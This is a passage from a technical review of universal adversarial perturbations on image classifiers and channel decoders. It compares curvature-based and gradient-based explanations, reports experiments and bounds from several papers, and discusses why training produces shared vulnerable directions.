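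For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a fifth of the random-noise norm is roughly 11 times the distance to the boundary. In the curved model, a purely sideways step of that length reaches the boundary if κ is about 0.008. This value of κ is the curvature the result would require, calculated rather than measured.

A rate of 85% is well above the 50% limit for random vectors under the simplest flat model, so the result requires either curvature or more than one boundary near each image.

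Random vectors from the normal subspace S_f fooled fewer images than random vectors of the same norm from S_c. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that curvature governs a classifier's robustness to universal perturbations. The comparison shows that second derivatives contain useful information that the leading normals lack. But it covers only one small network, and S_c may contain much of the normals, as the 200-dimensional subspace S does. A stricter test would use only vectors in S_c that are perpendicular to S_f.

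Results from Jetley and colleagues suggest considerable overlap. They projected images onto the most curved directions and measured how accurately networks classified them. Accuracy followed much the same pattern when they replaced these directions with the leading singular vectors of a collection of DeepFool perturbations, which can be computed without second derivatives. They did not compare the fooling rates of random vectors from the two subspaces, so their result does not contradict the advantage of S_c over S_f on LeNet.

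### Normal sections and transfer

The iterative algorithm uses no information about curvature, so the perturbations it finds need not lie along curved directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore drew normal sections of the boundary, for CaffeNet on ImageNet and LeNet on CIFAR-10, in planes that contain r(x) and a universal perturbation found by the algorithm. The boundary curved strongly around the images in these planes but was nearly flat in planes that contain r(x) and a random direction.

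Since the perturbation was chosen because it fools the network on most images, any drawing would show the boundary close by in that direction. The bend in the boundary is evidence for the curved model, because in the flat model the boundary would be straight and a slightly tilted vector would cross it. The CaffeNet drawings extend this evidence to a network for large photographs. However, the drawings cover only a handful of images and show the boundary's shape without giving a value for κ.

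To test whether similar curved subspaces could explain transfer between networks, the group computed the principal angles between the S_c subspaces of LeNet and NiN. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Later angles are found the same way among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The first few angles were very small, so the two subspaces nearly share some directions. For two random 100-dimensional subspaces of the same input space, all the principal angles would be at least about 69 degrees.

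For ImageNet, they computed S_c on CaffeNet, fixed one direction in it, and plotted normal sections of VGG-16's decision boundary along that direction. The boundary was positively curved in most of these sections, while sections along random directions served as the flat baseline. But CaffeNet's universal perturbation fools VGG-16 less than half as often as it fools CaffeNet, so any common subspace explains only part of each network's vulnerability.

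Vectors drawn from S_c also differ from one another, with normalized inner products below 0.1 in the examples the group shows. Two random vectors in m dimensions typically have a normalized inner product of about 1/√m, so one would expect values this low if m were about 100 or more.

### Reversing the sign

Under the curved model, a universal perturbation v and its negative −v can both fool the same image, so adding −v to the same images as v tests the model.

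The LeNet experiment contains such a test, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not present it as one. A uniform draw from S_c is as likely to produce −v as v. If the 85% fooling rate is an average over many draws, the fooling rates of v and −v sum to 170% on average, so both signs must change the label for at least 70% of the combinations of image and vector.

Several flat boundaries around an image could produce the same numbers, but the class of the perturbed image can distinguish the two explanations. In a linear classifier, every class region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If x + v and x − v are both in the class "frog", then x must be too, because it lies halfway between them. Adding v and subtracting v therefore cannot both move an image into the same new class in a linear classifier, however many classes it has.

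For each class c, Jetley and colleagues took images from other classes and moved each to its boundary with c. There they computed the Hessian of c's score minus the original class's score, and then averaged these Hessians over the images. They did not project onto the boundary's tangent plane, so the eigenvectors of the average may partly reflect how the scores change along the normals. They then added the leading eigenvectors to images, with both signs and at increasing lengths, for four combinations of network and dataset.

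Moving along the most positively curved direction, with either sign, raised the score of class c until it exceeded that of every other class. Longer steps moved a larger share of images into c. In one example, NiN labelled a deer as a frog whether faint diamond-shaped stripes were added or subtracted. The most negatively curved directions moved images out of c with either sign, and the flat directions had almost no effect.

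For most images, the score of class c was roughly symmetrical about some point along the direction and rose or fell steadily on both sides of it. The shape of this curve hardly depended on the image, and the image's other content mainly shifted the curve up or down. Where the score rises on both sides, moving either way along the direction brings the image closer to the boundary with c, as the curved model assumes. The point of symmetry is not always the image itself, so a short step one way can work better than a short step the other way.

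Jetley and colleagues also use this link between directions and classes to explain the dominant labels in the 2016 experiments, since a direction that raises one class's score for almost every image would push images from many classes to that label.

They attribute part of the symmetry to natural images. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky have opposite contrast but the same label, so it helps a classifier to respond to a pattern and its negative in the same way. MNIST digits always have the same contrast, so networks trained on them may be exceptions to the symmetry. If this explanation is right, universal perturbations should be more sensitive to sign where contrast is fixed.

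These curvature-based tests used networks for small images. For ImageNet, Jetley and colleagues switched to the directions obtained from DeepFool perturbations.

### Later networks

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured principal curvatures at 50 boundary points of a ResNet, a more recent type of network, trained on CIFAR-10. They claim to correct errors in earlier estimates, including those of 2018, and checked their formula on simple surfaces of known curvature. The earlier formulas contain at least one slip. The *Empirical study* prints the projection with the gradient in place of the unit normal, which is correct only where the gradient has length 1.

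The new measurements broadly match the old ones. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, and the mean curvature tended to be negative in networks with ordinary training. Networks trained on adversarial examples had flatter boundaries.

For each image, Paiton and colleagues also searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. The distance to the boundary grew slowly over the first 50 directions. The boundary curved notably more in the subspaces spanned by these directions than in random subspaces, so the curvature was again greater in directions where the network is most vulnerable.

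In these subspaces too, however, the mean curvature of the ordinarily trained network tended to be negative, whereas the average in LeNet's S_c was positive. The two results are compatible because Paiton and colleagues chose directions by their distance to the boundary for one image at a time, while the directions in S_c were chosen for positive curvature across many images. But a boundary that bends away from the image cannot explain why so many perpendicular directions lead quickly out of the class. Either the boundary turns back towards the image beyond the contact point, which makes curvature at that point a poor guide to the boundary's shape further out, or the boundaries with other classes are close, and part of the vulnerability comes from having several boundaries nearby.

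Each subspace is specific to one image, so the experiment does not test whether images share their curved directions. It adds evidence about principal curvatures but not about S_c, for which the evidence still comes from LeNet, NiN, CaffeNet and VGG-16. Paiton and colleagues leave larger comparisons across architectures, particularly networks with ReLUs, to future work. All the networks in these curvature studies are convolutional, so the studies provide no direct evidence that vision transformers have a shared curved subspace, even though universal perturbations work on vision transformers.

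## Explanations from gradients, without curvature

Finding a network's curved subspace requires computing second derivatives at points on the decision boundary. Several groups have found universal perturbations using only first derivatives, computed at the images themselves. Their success suggests a simpler explanation that does not involve curvature, in which the gradients at different images point in similar directions.

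The oldest version of this explanation is the linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) splits it into three claims: networks behave like linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations align with the networks' weight vectors, and different networks learn similar functions. If these claims hold, one perturbation works on many images because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, and on many networks because their weights are similar. Deep networks are less linear than this hypothesis assumes, and their gradients change from image to image. Later work therefore assumes only that the gradients at most images have sizeable components along the same few directions.

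### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the pattern that most disturbs a hidden layer, one of the stages between the image and the class scores. Their method needs no labels and no boundary points. Let f_i(x) be the list of outputs of layer i, and let J_i(x) be its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel value. For a small v,

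f_i(x + v) − f_i(x) ≈ J_i(x)v

For a batch of images x_1, …, x_b, they maximise the total change

Σ_j ‖J_i(x_j)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = L

Stacking the Jacobians vertically turns this into a problem about a single matrix, and the solution is that matrix's (p,q)-singular vector. With p = q = 2, this is the ordinary leading singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose p = ∞, which limits the change to each pixel value separately, and q = 10, which gives most weight to the outputs that change most.

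For an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, storing the stacked matrix would take about 30 terabytes. The power method avoids this because it needs only products of the matrix with vectors. Each round multiplies the current v by the matrix, raises every entry of the result to the ninth power, and multiplies by the transposed matrix. With p = ∞, the round ends by keeping only the sign of each entry, so the final pattern changes every pixel value by +L or −L. If the batch is a single image and the "layer" is the network's loss, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

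The following table gives the results for 64 images and a limit of 10 out of 255, tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The layers are in order of distance from the input, nearest first.

| Layer | VGG-16: largest singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: largest singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
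| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

On ResNet50, the best layer gave a fooling rate of 44%. Khrulkov and Oseledets report that networks with larger singular values tend to have higher fooling rates, and they propose the largest singular value as a measure of robustness. Their results give this little support. ResNet50 has smaller singular values and a lower best fooling rate than the VGG networks, but VGG-16 has a lower best rate than VGG-19 despite having larger singular values in all four layers of the table. Within VGG-16, the singular value grows fivefold from the first row to the last while the fooling rate falls slightly.

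The scale of a hidden layer may explain why the link is so weak. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights doubles the singular value of the hidden layer between them without changing any prediction. A singular value can therefore measure robustness only after it is corrected for scale.

The method needs very few images. A batch of 16 gave a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19, and with q = 5 the rate levelled off at about 63% as the batch grew. The iterative procedure of 2016 reached only about 20% with 128 images, but with 10,000 images it reached 77.8% on VGG-19 at the same limit. The singular vector therefore accounts for much of the network's vulnerability but not all of it.

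VGG-19's vector fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than those networks' own vectors did. The direction that moves a hidden layer most evidently doesn't always change the most labels. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that their patterns, which look like textures of fine edges, disrupt low-level edge detection that many networks share.

These results do not rule out curvature. The total change in the layer is the same for v and −v, so the method gives no reason to prefer either sign. With one flat boundary per image, a rate of 63% is possible only if the boundary normals happen to point mostly in the chosen direction. Otherwise, that rate requires several boundaries around each image, or curvature.

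Linearising a hidden layer also leaves all the later layers nonlinear. Write the score difference as F(x) = g(f_i(x)), where g stands for the rest of the network and G is its Hessian. If layer i itself is nearly linear, the second derivative of F along v is approximately

vᵀHv ≈ (J_i v)ᵀ G (J_i v)

The change in the layer, J_i v, appears twice in the expression for curvature. The decision boundary can therefore bend strongly in a direction that moves the layer strongly, even though the search used only first derivatives. Khrulkov and Oseledets did not measure the curvature along their vectors, so their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

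### Viable subspaces and margins

Dohmatob and colleagues turned the first-order account into general bounds. They consider a classifier with two classes and one score f, which is positive for one class and zero or negative for the other. The attacker starts from inputs with a positive score and tries to bring the score down to zero. (This f has the opposite sign to F, which is negative at the input.)

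The margin of an input is its score divided by the length of its gradient:

m(x) = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

This is the exact distance to the boundary for a linear classifier and an estimate of it for a network, where it takes one gradient computation instead of a search.

A subspace V is viable with parameters α and δ if, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, the projection of the unit gradient η(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ onto V has length at least α. The fooling rate of V at budget ε is the fraction of inputs for which some vector in V of length at most ε changes the label.

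A random k-dimensional subspace is viable with α close to √(k/d), which again gives the √(d/m) law for semi-random noise. The span of the k leading eigenvectors of ηηᵀ averaged over the inputs is a much better choice. If the k largest eigenvalues sum to s, this subspace is viable for any α below √s, with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²), the same bound as for boundary normals. For example, if ten directions account for 80% of the unit gradients' squared length, at least 76% of the gradients have a projection of 0.4 or more onto their span.

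To get from alignment to a fooling rate, Dohmatob and colleagues need a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Let L be that limit, so that the gradients at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Now take a step of length s from x, inside V, in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If p is the length of the gradient's projection onto V, then

f(x + step) ≤ f(x) − sp + Ls²/2

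The term sp is the fall that a linear score would show, and Ls²/2 is the most that a changing gradient can take back. As long as s is at most p/L, the second term is no more than half the first, so the score falls by at least sp/2. At viable inputs p is at least α‖∇f(x)‖, and a step of length ε therefore brings the score to zero whenever m(x) ≤ αε/2. If all but a share γ of the inputs also have gradients of length β or more, then

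fooling rate of V ≥ P( m(x) ≤ αε/2 ) − δ − γ, for ε ≤ αβ/L

In the example with ten directions, suppose every margin is at most 2, every gradient has length at least β, and L is small enough to allow ε = 10. Then αε/2 = 2, so the bound guarantees a fooling rate of at least 76%.

This first-order account still includes curvature. The constant L bounds the second derivatives, and the factor of one half covers the worst case, in which the boundary bends away from the input. Bending can only weaken this guarantee, whereas in the curved model the perturbation is possible because the boundary bends around the input.

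When f is convex, the boundary never bends around the inputs under attack. A companion result shows that in this case, if no gradient has a projection onto V longer than α, the fooling rate of V cannot exceed P( m(x) ≤ αε ). The margins and the alignment of the gradients almost completely determine how vulnerable such classifiers are. A network can exceed this limit only if its score is not convex, for example because the boundary bends around the inputs.

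In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at every crease, so no finite L exists. Dohmatob and colleagues give a second bound for this case, assuming that the gradient changes by at most θ within a radius R of each input. A step of length ε ≤ R then succeeds if m(x) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε. (The paper's theorem has 1 − θ/(αβ) instead of α − θ/β, omitting a factor of α.) They prove that very wide ReLU networks with random hidden weights satisfy the gradient assumption with high probability. For fully trained networks, they report only that they observed nearly constant gradients around each input.

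They tested the bounds on three networks. Two were small ReLU networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, applied to simulated Gaussian data. One had all random weights, and in the other only the output layer had been trained. The third was a fully trained LeNet that distinguished the MNIST digits 0 and 8.

For each network, the group ran gradient attacks inside random subspaces of several dimensions. They then took the gradient directions at 1,000 examples, computed the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and tested it as a perturbation on separate examples. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest in all three networks, and the fooling rate along its eigenvector rose quickly with ε. The measured rates stayed above the theoretical lower bounds in every test.

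Each of these problems has only two classes, so the same decision boundary applies to all inputs. A shared gradient direction is much less surprising in this setting than in a network with 1,000 classes, and the tests do not show that one direction dominates in such a network.

### One direction is not yet one vector

When the fooling rate of a subspace is measured, the vector can differ for each input. In a ten-dimensional subspace, an attacker can combine the ten directions differently for each image. Even in a one-dimensional subspace, the attacker can add the vector to one image and subtract it from another. Dohmatob and colleagues call the one-dimensional case a universal perturbation, but their bounds for smooth and nearly flat classifiers guarantee only a universal direction.

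*Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) shows how much it matters whether the perturbation's sign can be chosen separately for each image. Let g_1, …, g_n be the gradients of the network's loss (a measure of how badly it misses the correct label) at n images, and let ḡ be their mean. To first order, adding the same vector v to every image raises the average loss by v·ḡ, so the fixed vector of a given length that raises it most points along ḡ.

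If each image may instead use its own multiple τ of a unit vector v, at a cost of λτ²/2, the best choice for image i gains

max over τ of [ τ(v·g_i) − λτ²/2 ] = (v·g_i)² / (2λ)

The direction with the largest average gain is the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix, which is the average of g gᵀ. Changing the sign of g leaves g gᵀ unchanged, so gradients that point in opposite directions reinforce each other in this matrix, although they cancel in the mean.

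In a linear classifier with two balanced classes, the loss gradients of the two classes point in opposite directions along the normal to the decision boundary. The mean gradient is therefore close to zero, and to first order no fixed vector raises the average loss, yet the leading eigenvector is the normal. A large leading eigenvalue is thus good evidence for a universal direction, but it doesn't show whether the same sign of that direction works across inputs.

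The test by Dohmatob and colleagues has a related complication. Their theorem uses the plain average of ηηᵀ, but the main text describes a test that first subtracts the mean gradient direction, while the appendix gives the matrix without the subtraction. Subtracting the mean removes the component that the gradients share, which is what would make a fixed vector effective. For a linear classifier, where all the η are identical, it would leave a matrix of zeros.

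Gupta and colleagues use class-wise perturbations, in which the image's class determines the sign. These perturbations fooled classifiers on 87.5% of MNIST digits and 51.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8–10% for random perturbations. On MNIST, they also pointed in much the same directions as the leading singular vectors of perturbations computed for individual images. Images of one class therefore seem to share both a direction and a sign.

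The extent of this sharing varies greatly between classes. On VGG-16, the fooling rate was below 20% for 77 ImageNet classes and above 80% for 37. An explanation based on a small set of common gradient directions would have to account for why some classes are much less exposed to them than others.

Choi and Farnia also report that adding their leading eigenvector to every image with the same sign works about as well as, or better than, adding universal perturbations from gradient ascent. One sign can work this well only if the gradients tend to point in that direction or if both signs change labels. Label changes with both signs would fit either the curved model or several flat boundaries around each image.

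The same paper argues that no fixed perturbation v can work against every network that an architecture allows. A network can cancel a known v by subtracting it from every input, which requires changing only the biases of the first layer. In any family of networks closed under such shifts, every v, including v = 0, therefore has the same effect on the network that resists it best. When a universal perturbation transfers, the reason must lie in which networks training produces.

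### How few examples suffice

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) reduced the method to its simplest form in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*. They run any ordinary attack on a few images, scale each perturbation to length 1, stack them in a matrix, and take its leading singular vector. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* had applied the same idea to radio signals in 2018.

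Kamath and colleagues obtained useful universal vectors from perturbations of 64 images, whether they computed the perturbations with gradients, the fast gradient sign method or DeepFool. They tested the vectors on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 for ImageNet and on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. They describe the fooling rates as comparable to those of earlier universal attacks at reasonable norms. Batches of 128 or 1,024 images did no better than 64. For comparison, they ran the 2016 iterative procedure on the same 64 images, far fewer than the 10,000 in its original test.

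Their first theorem relates the fooling rate to the leading eigenvalue λ of the average of uuᵀ, where u is the unit attack direction at an image. Let v be the corresponding eigenvector, and let a be the fooling rate of the original attack, in which each image has its own perturbation. For any number c below √λ, the direction v with free sign has a fooling rate of at least

a − (1 − λ)/(1 − c²)

at a length of 1/c times the longest individual perturbation. The theorem's wording suggests a single vector, but its proof shows only that one of the two signs works for each image.

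Since a is at most 1, this guarantee cannot exceed λ. A guarantee of even 50% would require a single direction to hold at least half of the squared length of all the attack directions. The matrix of CaffeNet's 50,000 normals would then need a leading singular value of at least 158, but the plot of its singular values in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis ends at 5. The theorem therefore probably does not explain why the method works on ImageNet.

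The theorem also assumes that every perturbation that reaches the tangent plane at the boundary point changes the label. Kamath and colleagues justify this partly by the positive curvature in the theory of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, so their argument depends partly on the curvature account even though it uses only gradient directions. As in the flat model, the assumption holds if the boundary bends around the image but can fail if it bends away.

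The second theorem concerns the number of images. The leading eigenvector from a sample approximates the true one once the sample size is of the order of

(1/λ) · ln d / t²

where t is the permitted relative error in the matrix. The closeness of the eigenvectors also depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the input dimension, so it need not be large even for ImageNet. What matters more is whether one direction stands out clearly from the rest.

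Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, prove a similar bound with explicit constants. For gradients of length at most 1, N samples and an eigenvalue gap Δ, the angle between the estimated direction and the true one satisfies

sin(angle) ≤ (4√2/Δ) · √( ln(4d/η)/N )

with probability at least 1 − η. For an ImageNet-sized input, a gap of 0.5 and η = 0.05, keeping the angle below 30 degrees would take about 8,300 images. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their own bound is likewise weaker than their experiments, in which 64 images were enough.

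Channel decoders, which recover a transmitted message from a noisy signal, provide a test on data very different from photographs. Lei and colleagues studied two transformer-based decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT. They computed the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix of the loss gradients and added it to every received signal, at 0.1% of the signal's norm. The table gives CrossMPT's failures on one short code at the lowest noise level they tested.

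| Perturbation | Messages decoded wrongly |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 |
| Random, same norm | 1 in 9,800 |
| Universal, from gradient ascent | 1 in 640 |
| Universal, leading eigenvector | 1 in 340 |
| Separate for each signal, one gradient step | 1 in 170 |

The eigenvector caused nearly 30 times as many failures as random noise, but half as many as a gradient step computed separately for each signal. For networks of this kind, a single first-order direction accounts for much of the vulnerability.

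The shared direction also appears to come from the learned decoders rather than the code. On a longer code, Lei and colleagues used gradient ascent to compute a universal perturbation for ECCT, then tested it on other decoders. CrossMPT's failure rate rose from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 880, while the failure rate of min-sum, a conventional decoding algorithm, rose only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,700.

### Low rank for one image and for many

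Calling adversarial perturbations "low rank" can mean two things, and only one of them supports a shared subspace. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, to first order, the minimal perturbation at an image is a combination of two rows of the network's Jacobian at that image, one for the current class and one for the nearest rival. With C classes the Jacobian has C rows, so the perturbation lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions.

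However, each image has its own Jacobian and therefore its own subspace. If the Jacobians of different images had nothing in common, every perturbation would still satisfy the theorem, but no universal perturbation would follow.

The measurements in the paper have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues treat each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixels and record how an attack changes its singular values, averaged over 1,000 images. Most of the values barely change, for both a vision transformer and convolutional networks. This result describes the visual structure of individual perturbations, but doesn't show whether the perturbations of different images lie in the same subspace.

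Their attacks provide more relevant evidence. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them, on gradients from a reference model and an auxiliary set of images. Attacks on other models needed fewer queries and succeeded more often when confined to the compressed space. This worked even when the reference model and images differed substantially from those being attacked. Gradients from different images and networks must therefore share some structure, though the attack still chose a separate perturbation for each image.

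*Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes directions in which the data vary from directions to which the network is sensitive. The active subspace depends on the network because it comes from the network's gradients, whereas the leading principal component depends only on the images. This distinction fits the finding for LeNet that differences between images lie mostly outside the subspace in which the boundary curves.

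### The objections to the curvature theory

Dohmatob and colleagues object that the conditions in the theory of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are hard to check, and that the subspace must align with the gradients everywhere. They direct both objections at the theory as a whole, but the objections do not apply equally to its two theorems.

The curved-model theorem is even harder to check than the flat one. It also requires the Hessian at the closest boundary point, and its quadratic model must hold over the full length of the perturbation, which no measurement at a single point can confirm.

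The alternative bounds are only partly easier to verify. They require a limit on how much the gradient changes throughout a region, not just at the sampled inputs. The constant L does not exist for ReLU networks, and the proof of near-constant gradients does not apply to trained networks. The margin can also be misleading, since it equals the distance to the boundary only if the score falls at a constant rate all the way there.

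The objection about alignment is correct for the flat-model theorem but not for the curved-model theorem, which lets the normals point anywhere. The curved-model theorem instead requires the boundary to bend around almost every image in most directions of the subspace. This is also a demanding global condition, but it is about curvature rather than alignment, so the objection does not apply to it.

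A viable subspace must also align with the gradients at most inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues only relax this requirement, by allowing any projection length α and any share δ of exceptions.

The two accounts differ most clearly over directions perpendicular to the gradient. Dohmatob and colleagues state that if a subspace is perpendicular to the gradient at an input, no perturbation within it can bring the input closer to the boundary. This is true for a linear score. In the curved model, however, a step perpendicular to the normal reaches the boundary with either sign. Universal perturbations built only from directions perpendicular to nearly all the gradients would therefore be strong evidence for curvature, and a failure to find any would favour the first-order account. Neither group reports such a test.

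### Bounded regions

Dohmatob and colleagues prove one result for a single fixed vector, assuming that the region of the class under attack is bounded and that the inputs are spread evenly throughout it.

The simplest case is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Shift every point by a vector of length ε. The points that remain inside started in the overlap between the ball and a copy of it shifted the opposite way. The overlap is shaped like a lens and fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4). Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the share of points that stay inside is at most

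(1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−dε²/8)

For CIFAR-10 images d is 3,072, and for a shift of a tenth of the radius the exponent is −3.84. At most 2.2% of the points therefore remain inside the ball, and at least 97.8% move out. The actual share moved out is about 99.4%. The direction of the shift doesn't matter, because a ball is symmetric in every direction.

For other shapes, Dohmatob and colleagues use a classical rearrangement inequality. Among all regions of a given volume, a ball overlaps most, on average, with randomly shifted copies of itself, so points leave any other region at least as easily on average. The theorem as stated contains an extra factor of two. For a region with the same volume as the ball, it guarantees that some vector one tenth as long as the ball's radius moves at least 61% of the points out of the region.

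The large fooling rate depends on curvature, although the result looks like the purest case against it because it requires no measurement of how the boundary bends. A ball's boundary bends around every point inside it, in every direction. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the volume lies just under the surface, at an average depth of about 1/3,072 of the radius. If each point instead faced a flat boundary, the tangent plane at the nearest surface point, the same shift would carry only about 43% of the points across. The curved surface raises the share to 99.4% and makes v and −v equally effective.

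The gradients in this example have no preferred direction either. With f(x) = (1 − ‖x‖²)/2, the gradient at x points towards the center, so gradients at evenly spread points cover all directions equally. No small subspace contains more than its proportional share of them, yet every sufficiently long vector is a universal perturbation. Steps perpendicular to the gradient also lead out of the ball, contrary to the general statement about perpendicular subspaces.

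The theorem predicts far more label changes than trained networks show. For CaffeNet, a ball with the same volume as the box of possible images has a radius of about 24,000 in pixel values. In so many dimensions, a class region that fills a thousandth of the box has almost the same equivalent radius. If natural images were spread evenly through such regions, adding random vectors of norm 2,000 would on average leave fewer than one image in a billion with its original label. In the 2016 experiment, random vectors of that norm left about 90% of labels unchanged.

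The theorem's weak point is its assumption that inputs are spread evenly. A point drawn uniformly at random from the box of possible images looks like television static, and almost all such points lie extremely close to the edge of their region. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the theorem still holds under a weaker condition, that the data's density is bounded away from zero throughout the region. Natural images do not meet that condition either, because they are absent from almost all of the region that a network assigns to their class.

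## Why training produces shared directions

The theorems on universal perturbations assume a single subspace that, for most images, either contains the normals to the decision boundary or contains directions along which the boundary curves. They don't explain how a trained network acquires such a subspace. Researchers have looked for the cause in the features that separate the classes, the way gradient descent combines those features, and the structure of photographs and convolutional layers.

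### Directions that carry the class

Jetley and colleagues argue that a network is most vulnerable along the directions it uses to distinguish classes. To test this, they ranked the eigenvectors of each class's averaged Hessian by curvature. They kept a fixed number of directions from each class, choosing the most positively curved, the most negatively curved, both, or the flattest. They then merged the directions from all classes into one subspace, replaced every image with its projection onto that subspace, and measured accuracy as the subspace grew.

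In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions was enough to determine the classification. Positively and negatively curved directions were about equally useful, while the flattest directions were much less so. Training and test accuracy were nearly the same over the most curved directions and diverged only over the less curved ones. What the network learned along the most curved directions therefore also holds for new images, so its sensitivity along them is not overfitting in the usual sense.

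Vulnerability followed the same pattern. The more useful a subspace was for classification, the larger the share of an adversarial perturbation's length that lay in it. This held for DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and universal perturbations. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to chosen subspaces, it found short perturbations in those where the projected images were still recognisable, but needed much longer ones elsewhere.

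For ImageNet, they removed directions by shrinking each image and enlarging it again before AlexNet classified it. Shrinking from 227 to 100 pixels a side discards about four fifths of the input's dimensions. They then added DeepFool perturbations computed for the unmodified network, either at their original length or scaled up by 5 or 10 times. The table gives the results for 2,000 test images.

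| Side after shrinking (pixels) | Accuracy | Labels changed, original length | Labels changed, 5 times | Labels changed, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 120 | 51.8% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

Shrinking the images appears to defend well against perturbations of the original length, but the perturbations regain most of their effect at ten times that length. Even then, their norm is only about 1.5% of an average image's. An attacker who designs the perturbation for the shrunken images can use a shorter one. Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing the vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy and leaves the network open to attack along the directions it still uses.

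Usefulness explains why label-changing vectors exist in these subspaces, but not why they are so short. If a network's decision depends only on an image's projection onto a subspace, then replacing that projection with another image's gives the first image the second's label. The vector needed for this is the difference between the two projections, and its norm can be tens of thousands in pixel values. DeepFool's perturbations for AlexNet had an average norm of only 64. Jetley and colleagues accept that the features alone do not cause the problem, since the same subspaces contain what people recognise in the images. They attribute it to how strongly the network responds to small amounts of each feature.

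### Boundaries that follow the features

We don't know which directions distinguish the classes in real photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, first built a dataset with a known one. It had 10,000 points with 100 coordinates each. The two classes differed along a single direction, and the other 99 contained only Gaussian noise. They trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers on these points, then searched each of several subspaces for the shortest vector that would change a point's predicted label.

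| Subspace searched | 5th percentile | Median distance | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discriminative direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 perpendicular directions | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| Three random directions | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |
| Three random directions perpendicular to the discriminative one | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |

Although the network had far more capacity than the task required, its decision boundary cut across the one useful direction, and its output was almost insensitive to the rest. Since that direction is the same for every point, the boundary's normals near different points line up. The features in the data therefore produce the shared normal subspace that the flat-model theorem assumes.

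To test the idea on photographs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described each image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). A network trained on CIFAR-10 had boundaries at similar distances across all frequencies. When they trained a new network on the same images with the high frequencies removed, its boundaries were much farther away in the high-frequency directions. Training the original network on the filtered images for a few more epochs had the same effect.

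This experiment also limits the claim that a network needs its vulnerable directions. The ordinary network depended heavily on fine detail and classified only 27.5% of the filtered images correctly. The network trained on filtered images never learned from that detail, yet it lost only about 3 points of accuracy on the original images. Removing a direction after training can therefore reduce accuracy far more than never learning it.

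A second artificial dataset had two features, either of which the network could use to separate the classes. Along one direction, the classes alternated at intervals of 10 units, so a boundary midway between neighbouring groups would be 5 units from each. Along another direction, the classes differed by a small, adjustable amount. When that amount was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern and nearly ignored the small difference. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to using only the small difference, although this put the boundary much closer to the data. Both solutions classified every test point correctly, so accuracy cannot explain the switch. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to connect points of the same class by straight paths that stay inside one region.

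The alternating solution also shows how several flat boundaries, even parallel ones, can produce a universal perturbation. Each class had six groups, and a step of 10 units along the alternating direction moves every group except one at the end of the row onto a group of the other class. This single vector therefore changes the labels of at least 11 in 12 points, and so does its negative.

Small changes to the training data can also remove a direction that the network already uses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues moved just 100 CIFAR-10 training images along the images' adversarial perturbations and continued training. The boundary near those images moved much further away in those directions, but it changed far less near unmodified images. The directions a network becomes sensitive to therefore depend on the exact training points as well as on the features available.

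### How gradient descent chooses

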